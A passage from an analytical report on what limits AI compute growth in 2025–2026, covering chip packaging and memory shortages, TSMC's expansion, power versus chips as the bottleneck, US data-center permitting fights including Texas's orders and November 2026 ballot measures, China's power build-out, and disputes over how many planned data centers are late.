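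|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 19,000 | $4 billion |
| 2024 | 30,000–40,000 | $16 billion |
| 2025 | 70,000 | $35 billion |
| 2026 | Over 130,000 by year-end | About $50 billion |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 planned; 240,000–260,000 on optimistic forecasts | About $70 billion |

TSMC has repeatedly raised its targets for packaging capacity. In 2024 it planned to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). That December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a target of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The target later rose to 110,000, and TSMC now expects to pass 130,000. The supply of packaging has responded to demand much faster than the supply of gas turbines has.

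Even so, the shortage hasn't ended. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate from investors that CoWoS supply was about 20% short, and that outside packaging companies would help narrow the gap to 10% by the end of the year. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival process from Intel, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. The call also revealed a shortage of testing machines. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September.

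By then processor wafers had become scarce too. TrendForce reported that TSMC had met its production targets for its 3-nanometer process, which many AI chips use, but that demand was still higher. In July an analyst suggested that demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers was 30–50% above supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". TSMC also has less phone-chip production left for AI chips to displace. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 21%.

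### How HBM makes ordinary memory scarce

HBM consists of the same basic kind of memory, DRAM, that computers and phones use, and manufacturers can make either in the same factories. But Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory made with the same technology. HBM dies are bigger for the memory they hold, and manufacturers lose more of them in stacking. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM:

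total memory output = 0.80 + 0.20 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.87 of the old level

The company makes 13% less memory in total and 20% less ordinary memory. AI data centers also buy a lot of ordinary memory for their servers, which further reduces the supply for other buyers.

Prices show how severe the shortage has become. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times its level a year earlier, and operating profit was 80% of revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). No memory maker can quadruple its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products.

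Some of the memory for AI has come at the expense of consumer products. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to free supply for larger customers. In January the investment bank Macquarie was forecasting an 11.6% drop in smartphone sales for 2026, according to Longport, and Wei expected almost no growth in the number of phones or personal computers. AI buyers can outbid phone makers for memory, much as they can outbid other users for turbines, but the more they take from phone makers, the less is left to take.

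SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and that it has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Its signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so the sales it claims through 2029 include deals still under negotiation. Customers may also request twice what they need because they expect to receive half. But the contracts typically last five years and require deposits, so at least some of this demand is firm.

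Some chip designers are switching from twelve-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones, which yields three stacks from the same number of dies that used to make two. If each die also holds 4 gigabytes instead of 3, an eight-layer stack holds 32 gigabytes, not much less than the 36 in the old twelve-layer stack. A shortage of HBM can therefore reduce the memory on each AI chip before it reduces the number of chips. With less memory per chip, a large model may have to run on more chips at once.

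### Which shortages last longest

Manufacturing the most advanced processors requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory makers use them too. The table compares the wait for one of these machines with how long it takes to build the factories.

| New capacity | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging line in an existing building | 1–1.5 years | TSMC bought a Tainan plant in August 2024 and planned to start small-scale production there by the end of 2025 |
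| New packaging plant | 2–3 years | TSMC began building in Chiayi in 2024 and expects steady volume in 2027 |
| Memory plant | 2.5–3 years to full output | SK hynix announced its M15X plant in April 2024 and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026 |
| Leading-edge processor factory | 2–3 years to build | TSMC expects factories it began funding in 2026 to help mainly in 2028–29 |
| EUV machine | 1–1.5 years | ASML announced in July 2026 that it would expand output for 2028 |
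| New generation of processor technology | 5–7 years | TSMC plans volume production of its next generation, A14, in 2028 |

Packaging tools take seven to nine months from order to shipment, so a company with a suitable building can add a line within about a year. Testing machines are also relatively quick to add. Memory and processor factories take longer because they need hundreds of specialized machines and large clean rooms, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years, while TSMC estimates two to three. Epoch AI's figure is probably higher because it includes planning and the time needed to reach full output.

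TSMC can produce some extra wafers sooner by converting machines from its 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer production and moving work between factories. It has also decided to build another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, which it expects to start production in the first half of 2028. But in January it told investors that its 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

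The supply of chipmaking equipment could become a tighter limit. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October its finance chief described equipment supply as tight. TSMC orders well ahead, so it is better placed than a smaller company that suddenly wants to expand. But if every chipmaker tries to speed up at once, they will compete for ASML's output, and a larger construction budget at TSMC won't by itself produce more EUV machines.

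Memory may stay scarce longest. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026). Construction time is only part of the reason. The company plans to build the shells of its new factories early but open their clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Memory makers have lived through several gluts and don't want to cause another. SK hynix also benefits when buyers believe the shortage will last, since they then sign longer contracts. Its 2030 forecast is plausible, but a fall in AI spending could end the shortage much sooner.

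### Why TSMC doesn't build even faster

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025. In January 2026 it announced a budget of $52–56 billion for the year, and in July it raised this to $60–64 billion. It kept that range in October, although it raised its forecast for sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei attributed the July increase mainly to stronger demand and partly to higher machine prices, so not all of the extra money will add capacity. Between 10% and 20% of the budget goes to packaging, testing and related work.

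TSMC's planned capital spending is growing roughly in line with its sales. If revenue grows 44% in 2026, it will reach about $176 billion, and the middle of the budget range would be 35% of that, compared with 34% in 2025. TSMC could afford to build more, since its operating margin is close to 60% and it had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

Wei explained his caution in January on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for the company. Most of the cost of a chip factory is equipment, so idle capacity raises the cost of every chip, as it did for electricity from Insull's power stations. Compute researcher Lennart Heim says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it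 affect chatbots?* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and used less than 80% of its capacity. That is hard to believe of a company with so much cash, but a few half-empty factories would hurt its profits.

TSMC also discounts its customers' forecasts. Wei believes each forecast is honest, but he doesn't believe the total, because every chief executive is aggressive. Rival companies may each be planning to win the same business. TSMC has therefore sent its own staff to check the construction and power supply of US data centers, and in October it said their findings were good. It still planned cautiously for 2027, citing the effect of component prices and an uncertain economy on consumer demand.

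TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans 13 in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad. It expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometer chips in 2027. But Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in October that Wei couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests.

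Chip shipments are still growing quickly. Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips (TPUs) and has TSMC make them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips were also about 20% more powerful on average. One company's shipments can jump when it wins factory capacity from another, so the total across companies is a better guide to supply. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It has grown faster than TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, partly because each new generation of chips does more computing.

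### The concentration in Taiwan

Most of TSMC's leading-edge factories are in Taiwan, as are its advanced packaging plants, which are spread over six areas of the island. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power failure could therefore suddenly cut the world's supply of AI chips, a separate risk from supply growing too slowly. TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips to be in Arizona eventually. It also plans two packaging plants there, according to 赵's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, many of the processors made in Arizona will still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged.

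### Were chips or power the bottleneck?

The evidence for 2025 is mixed on whether power or chips are the bottleneck. A power shortage should leave chips piling up while their owners wait for powered buildings, whereas a chip shortage should leave powered buildings empty.

Microsoft gave the clearest example of chips held up by a lack of power. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Amazon's chief executive had called power the biggest constraint that July, though he also mentioned chips. In Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia is based, two new data centers of about 48 MW each stood empty because the local utility couldn't yet supply them with power.

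In October 2025, TSMC called its supply of both wafers and packaging for AI very tight, according to VectorShift. This is consistent with Nadella's account, because Microsoft could have had more chips than it could use in some places while other companies waited for theirs. Power and buildings were the bottleneck for at least some of the largest buyers in 2025, but probably not for the industry as a whole.

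For 2026, the evidence points more strongly to chips than to power as the tighter limit. Cloud companies told Wei in January that they had started working on power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. They had a motive to say this, because they wanted him to build more factories. But they have also signed long contracts for memory, paid much higher prices for it and accepted smaller HBM stacks, which they would have little reason to do if they already had more chips than they could power. SK hynix expects the power capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while their capital expenditure grows by over 60%, though some of that power may arrive late.

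Public reports of powered buildings standing empty for lack of chips are rare. That is only weak evidence against a chip shortage, because a company can fill a building gradually or keep older chips running in it. Usage limits on AI models don't settle the question either. When Anthropic tightened its limits in March 2026, users could tell it was short of compute, but not whether it lacked chips or somewhere to run them.

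The lack of large stockpiles is equally weak evidence that power is plentiful. TSMC checks data centers before it expands, so a power shortage could lead it to build fewer factories rather than leave finished chips in storage. The supplies of chips and power also have to grow together. If each of the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter draws about a kilowatt, the chips alone will need 0.8 GW. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 GW of site power per gigawatt of chips, which includes the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses, the total will be almost 2 GW.

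Chips are much easier to move than power. When a grid connection is late, the owner can often send the chips to another site, so the delay reduces total compute only if the other sites are full. But a missing memory stack or processor leaves the industry with one fewer chip, regardless of where power is available. So chips probably limited total AI compute more than power did in 2026, even though many individual data centers were waiting for electricity.

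## Do governments speed up data-center building or hold it back?

Developers who have ordered chips may still be waiting for permission to build, burn gas or connect to the grid. American governments have tried both to speed up data-center building and to hold it back. Since 2025, federal officials have offered developers public land and faster reviews. But in 2026 the Republican governor of Texas, who had courted the industry, ordered state agencies to stop approving data centers.

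### Who has to approve a data center

An American data center can need approval from federal, state and local governments. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a set of proposals for the federal government, lists land-use and environmental permits at each level as the six main types developers may need before construction. These requirements apply separately to the data center, its power plant and its transmission line. The times below combine Anthropic's estimates with legal deadlines and recent cases.

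| Approval | Who decides | When a project needs it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | The land isn't already zoned for a data center | Months with local support; years in a dispute |
| Air permit | State or local agency, under federal standards | Diesel backup generators or an on-site power plant | Weeks to months for small emitters; a year or more for large ones |
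| Water permits | State agency; Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | Construction runoff, filled wetlands, sometimes large withdrawals | Days for a standard runoff permit; up to a year or more for wetlands |
| Utility approval | State utility commission | The utility needs a new plant, line or special contract | 2–10 months in two recent cases; years for a long line |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | Federal land, money or permits | About 2 years for a full review |

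The two utility cases show how much depends on the regulators. Michigan's commission took seven weeks in late 2025 to approve the power contracts for a 1.4 GW campus that Oracle and OpenAI will use, skipping the usual full hearing. Louisiana's commission took about ten months to approve three gas plants for Meta.

Anthropic argued that a gigawatt site takes up to two years to build, so one due to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026. Many approvals take at least two years on average. Transmission lines take the longest, with new lines finished since 2005 averaging more than ten years. The Institute for Progress had concluded in 2024 that such delays made on-site power the most practical choice for the largest AI sites.

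Anthropic needs data centers and wants faster permits, so it had a reason to emphasize the slow cases. Developers can apply for most of these permits at the same time, and a privately funded site on private land often needs no federal environmental review. At New Carlisle, where county officials wanted the project, seven buildings were running sixteen months after contractors began clearing the land.

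Some developers also build first and get the permit later. xAI ran gas turbines at its first Memphis site without an air permit, arguing that temporary machines didn't need one. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived.

### Local refusals, pauses and lawsuits

Local opposition has become a common reason for data-center projects to fail or stall. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Mills doesn't give the capacity of these projects or the number that went ahead, so the count doesn't show how much computing power the opposition has blocked or delayed.

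A refusal doesn't always end a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data center city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

Opponents object to rising power bills, noise, water use and pollution from gas generators, and they point out that a finished data center employs few people. A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new local data centers (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*).

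Officials can declare a moratorium, a temporary stop on applications or approvals while they write new rules, instead of refusing projects one by one. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun is in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, declared the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026).

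A pause on applications usually doesn't affect projects that are already approved. Since a large data center takes one to three years to build, a pause that starts in 2026 mostly affects what opens in 2028 or later. Developers can use that time to find another county, so a pause in one place may reduce the national total very little. The effect is larger if many places pause at once, or if the one that pauses has power lines and fiber that developers can't easily find elsewhere.

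Developers would find it hard to overturn a short moratorium just because it costs them money. In a 2002 case about building around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Refusals and permanent bans can be easier to challenge in court. In September 2025, Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for the Oracle and OpenAI campus. The developer and landowners sued within days, relying partly on a state law that stops towns from completely excluding a land use that is needed. The township settled the next month and let the project go ahead.

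Residents have also sued to stop data centers. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearing. The county had approved the plan twenty months earlier, in December 2023.

### What Texas stopped

Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. Within a year he had restricted both of the main ways to power a data center there. He issued separate orders that stopped different things, though news reports often describe them as one freeze.

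| Order in 2026 | What it covered | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| June 10, to utility regulators | Stopped nothing; told them to make data centers pay for their grid infrastructure | In force |
| August 3, to utility regulators and ERCOT | New data-center connections to the ERCOT grid, until an audit is complete | In force; audit report due December 10 |
| September 21, to the environmental agency | Air and stormwater permits for data-center projects | Ended in mid-November |

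As written, the August order was broader than the June order (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). It required regulators to finish a data center audit before any data center moved forward, and to deny a connection to any project that failed (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT then had 474 GW of requests to connect, more than double the total in November 2025, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

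The order applied only to projects in ERCOT's connection process. Data centers already running could continue, and so could projects in El Paso and the parts of the Panhandle and East Texas on other grids.

The August order didn't stop ERCOT from processing projects. On August 20 the state utility commission let it continue during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which concluded that regulators had not halted data-center development. ERCOT planned to verify 250–300 projects of at least 75 MW, totaling roughly 200 GW, and to ask sites of at least 25 MW about their effects on nearby communities. Developers had to show that they controlled their land, had ordered equipment with long lead times and had posted $50,000 per megawatt. That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt, more than 150 times what SPP collects to study a project of that size.

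But no large data center could get approval to connect before mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT had expected to notify the first projects of their status on August 7, so the pause delayed them by about four months. The final delay may be shorter, because ERCOT had planned similar checks for later in the process and was now doing them early.

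BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or less than 1% of what the computing equipment and buildings cost.

The September order was potentially more serious because it blocked a way around the August one. Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to "issue no permits sought by data center projects" until the electricity and water audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). A developer who couldn't connect to ERCOT could still build a private gas plant, but would need an air permit. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, notes that efforts to protect ratepayers had pushed Texas developers off the grid, where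 environmental permits are the main control.

TCEQ didn't apply the order consistently. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). An automated filing system had continued to clear some construction permits. TCEQ suspended 17 of these approvals, shut down the system and made developers apply on paper.

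Abbott lost his reelection on November 3. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency had resumed issuing permits by November 16, according to Mesa. ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects but had not published its findings. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported the agency's statement that it had returned to its normal review process. The halt lasted less than eight weeks. One of the first approvals afterwards was an air permit for 35 turbines totaling about 750 MW at a $24 billion SpaceX data center planned in South Texas.

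Texas regulators had also been easing some rules. In September the utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to reach their construction milestones, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* reports that TCEQ rejected every request to challenge three air permits for a huge campus near Amarillo, against the advice of the state's public-interest office.

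The next governor, Democrat Gina Hinojosa, may restrict building for longer. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's orders on her first day and choose who chairs the utility commission and TCEQ. The legislature convenes a week before she takes office, but most laws it passes in the spring won't take effect until September 2027. If her moratorium lasted until September, it would be more than four times as long as Abbott's halt on permits.

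### What voters decided in November 2026

On the day Abbott lost, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and 40 of the results went against development. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In other contests, voters rejected proposals that favored data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain large developments.

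Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, about a fortieth of the computing capacity at New Carlisle. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five more Ohio towns with outright bans. Bonatesta counts three, perhaps because some of the bans have exceptions.

These votes came from places where people were already worried enough to put data centers on the ballot, so opposition is weaker nationally than in these results. Most of the places are small, and some of the measures were only advisory. A town's ban covers only its own land, and a developer looking for 500 acres can still choose among hundreds of counties.

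The state elections could matter more, because states control power lines, air permits and tax breaks. Besides Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia after campaigning for a statewide pause. Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after making data centers a central issue. In an October poll there, 71% of people supported a temporary ban on new construction. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll didn't measure concern about data centers separately from AI in general, or which policy voters wanted.

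### What federal measures have changed

President Trump has mostly tried to speed up construction. In an executive order on July 23, 2025, he told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centers that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand, and to make federal land available. Anthropic had made several similar proposals that month. The order helps most with projects that cross federal land or need a federal permit, but does little for a typical site on private land, which depends on local zoning and a state air permit.

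On federal land, developers can avoid state and local zoning. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and hoped to have them running by the end of 2027. The big AI sites that were running in 2026, such as New Carlisle and the two Colossus campuses, are on private land. Data centers on the four federal sites still need chips, turbines and transformers.

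**Faster reviews** have changed some timetables. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for full environmental reviews, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies over what a review must cover. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let developers start building the parts of a project that don't emit pollution before they have an air permit. Developers could then pour foundations a few months earlier, but this saves time only if the air permit would have been the last thing to arrive.

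Emergency orders have had the most immediate effect on power supply. The Department of Energy can order a power plant to run for 90 days at a time if it finds an emergency. In May 2025, a week before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. By the end of 2025 the department had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Together these plants have a capacity of about 4 GW, roughly a fifth of what SemiAnalysis expects new data centers to add in 2026.

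The emergency orders keep existing capacity from closing but add no new capacity. One of the units, at Craig in Colorado, was out of service with a broken valve when the order arrived. Campbell's owner put the net cost of staying open at about $80 million through September 2025, which customers across the region have to pay. The orders may therefore add to the complaints about bills that make voters oppose data centers.

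FERC's rules for large users may eventually matter more than any of these measures, but operators filed their main proposals only in November 2026. Anthropic also proposed steps that would reach further into state and local powers. The Department of Energy could join transmission projects as a partner to avoid lengthy state reviews, and the government could require utilities to connect data centers it considers critical to national security. The government could also lend to makers of turbines and grid parts, and keep a reserve of their products. These ideas address the slowest parts of a project, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of its options would have significant political or economic downsides. Overriding state regulators for data centers would probably be harder after November's votes.

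### Why China's power hasn't given it more compute

China shows how fast a government can expand electricity supply when it plans for growth. Its National Energy Administration reported 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16% more than a year earlier. The table compares that increase with approximate US figures.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | About 540 GW | 53 GW |
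| Growth in electricity use in 2025 | About 500 TWh | About 100 TWh |
| New high-voltage lines in a recent year | More than 18,000 miles, at 220 kilovolts and above | Under 1,000 miles, at 345 kilovolts and above |
| Typical construction permits | 3–6 months | Months to several years |

China's tenfold lead in new capacity overstates the difference, because about four-fifths of its additions were solar and wind, which on average generate a small share of their maximum output. Growth in electricity use is a better measure, and China's use still grew in one year by about as much as all the world's data centers consumed in 2025. The figures for power lines use different voltage thresholds, but the gap is too wide for that to explain most of it.

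At its 2025 growth rate, China's generating capacity would double in less than five years, which is faster than US utilities expanded between 1902 and 1929. But China's electricity use is growing by only about 5% a year, and at that rate would take fourteen years to double.

Chinese planners build power plants and transmission lines ahead of demand. State-owned companies run the grid and own most of the large power plants, and five-year plans coordinate new plants with the long lines that carry power from the west to the eastern cities. Since 2022 a national program has steered data centers toward eight regions, several of them in the west, where wind and solar power are plentiful. An American utility, by contrast, usually has to show regulators that customers need a new line before charging them for it, and several states may have to agree.

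The Chinese system has drawbacks. Coal plants run at about half their capacity on average, and residents are much less able to stop a project. Anthropic attributes some of China's building speed to looser permitting standards, which it doesn't want the United States to copy.

Yet most AI compute is in the United States. In Epoch AI's sample of AI supercomputers as of early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China had 15%. The main reason is China's limited access to advanced chips. The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, and of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps and produce more faulty chips.

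Plentiful power makes up for part of this. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a large system built from Huawei's 910C chips uses 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as one of Nvidia's racks:

computing per gigawatt, relative to Nvidia = 1 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 43%

A country adding hundreds of gigawatts a year can tolerate that, but extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Each has about 80% of the peak speed of an H100, so the year's output would equal about 480,000 H100s. New Carlisle alone had 818,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Huawei may have exceeded its plan.

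Government policy also sets part of the limit on chips. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which is more powerful than the chips it had been allowed to export. Chinese officials had earlier told companies to avoid some Nvidia chips so that they would buy domestic ones. Both governments could change these policies in weeks, while building a Chinese supplier of EUV machines would take many years, even as a top priority.

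### Does opposition grow with the build-out?

People who see permits and moratoria as political choices can point to Texas, where one notice from the governor's office stopped permits and another restarted them. They can also point to Michigan's seven-week approval, China's power lines and, in an emergency, wartime mobilization. In their view, a government that really wanted AI data centers could remove most of the legal delay but would still have to wait for turbines and transformers.

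But the officials who can remove restrictions answer to voters, and voters seem to turn against data centers as more are built. Abbott changed his position in less than a year, while requests to connect to his state's grid doubled. Loudoun County paused applications after hosting data centers for longer than almost anywhere else. The University of Pennsylvania researchers reported a sharp rise in opposition to local data centers. This doesn't prove that the build-out causes the opposition, since people may also be reacting to national news or to AI in general. Still, some of the burdens do grow with each new site.

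Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to Arshad. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so if suppliers passed on the whole Bay Area increase:

increase in the bill = 20% × 0.30 to 20% × 0.50 = 6–10%

The Cornell team found that data centers across four US grids paid for $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion of infrastructure their growth required. The costs fell hardest on rural and poorer households.

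Developers could easily pay the remaining $5.13 billion, which is less than the cost of 0.14 GW of computing equipment and buildings. Higher wholesale prices are harder to fix, because they fall only when supply catches up with demand, and new plants are waiting for turbines and grid connections. Developers who build their own gas plants put less pressure on the grid but bring noise and pollution closer to the neighbors. Texans have also objected to the 765-kilovolt power lines that state regulators approved partly to serve large users, according to Inside Climate News.

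Much therefore depends on whether opponents want better terms or no data centers at all. Hinojosa has mostly asked for better terms: union labor, an end to secret agreements, a local say over sites, no subsidies, and proof that households won't pay more for power or water. Repealing the state's sales-tax exemption already has support in both parties, and 23 of the 31 state senators back a bill to do it. At the 6.25% state rate, the tax on the $26 billion of servers and networking equipment in each gigawatt would be about $1.6 billion. That is more than five times BloombergNEF's highest estimate for the cost of the Texas audit, but it would add only about 4% to the price of a site. In the Ohio towns with a 25 MW limit, developers can't build large campuses on any terms.

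## How much AI capacity has been built, and how much is late?

In the spring of 2026, news sites used lists of announced projects to report that about half of the American data centers due to open that year would be late or canceled. Developers were still on course to open more capacity than in any earlier year, based on chip sales and satellite images of working sites.

### Where the "half" came from

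The figure came from Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) described the firm's method in February. Sightline lists data centers above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024, records when they are due to open, and looks for signs of construction. The list then held 777 sites totaling 190 GW. About 140 projects, totaling at least 16 GW worldwide, were due in 2026. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction and no visible progress on the other 11 GW. A large data center usually takes 12–18 months to build, so a site with no visible construction in February was unlikely to open by December.

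Counting all 11 GW as late would give 69%, but Sightline forecast only 30–50%. Its forecast is a judgment based largely on 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects pushed back their dates. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects rather than of capacity. The two shares would be the same only if the late projects were of average size.

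Sightline also has much better data on some developers than others. Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI's Stargate project don't share their timelines. Smaller and newer developers had the worst delays, according to Sightline's analyst, but established ones were late too. QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction after its promised date of late 2025.

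The claim grew stronger as it spread. Sightline Climate (2026) had written about capacity worldwide that would not be ready by the end of the year. Bloomberg used the firm's US figures in an article on April 1, and Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, then wrote that the sites would be "canceled or delayed". Sightline had found only nine cancellations, about 1% of the sites on its list. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same 777 sites and the same 5 GW under construction, attributing them to Currence, the firm's new name. His article looked like an update but added no evidence about the five months since Sightline's report.

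In June the firm's founders, Zou and Taylor, wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of announced US capacity will never get built. By then they were tracking more than 1,000 projects and scoring each on eight measures of credibility. Their June figure neither confirms nor replaces the one from February, which was about delays.

### Why SemiAnalysis disagrees

SemiAnalysis responded to the headlines on June 18 in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The firm tracks individual buildings through satellite images and local filings. It treats a project as high-risk until the developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. It puts high-risk projects in its forecast for 2028 or later, whatever date the developer has announced.

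Data City, for example, is a planned 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. SemiAnalysis records no delay because it had never expected the 300 MW, whereas a count based on announcements would record all of it as late. Over the previous six months, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers build to lease.

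Knuhtsen and colleagues also think Sightline misses a lot of construction. They found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than the 5 GW that Sightline counted. Sightline listed about 12 GW due in the United States in 2026, whereas SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW to open. Part of the gap probably comes from Sightline's rules, which leave out smaller sites and any campus announced before 2024, even if it opens new buildings in 2026.

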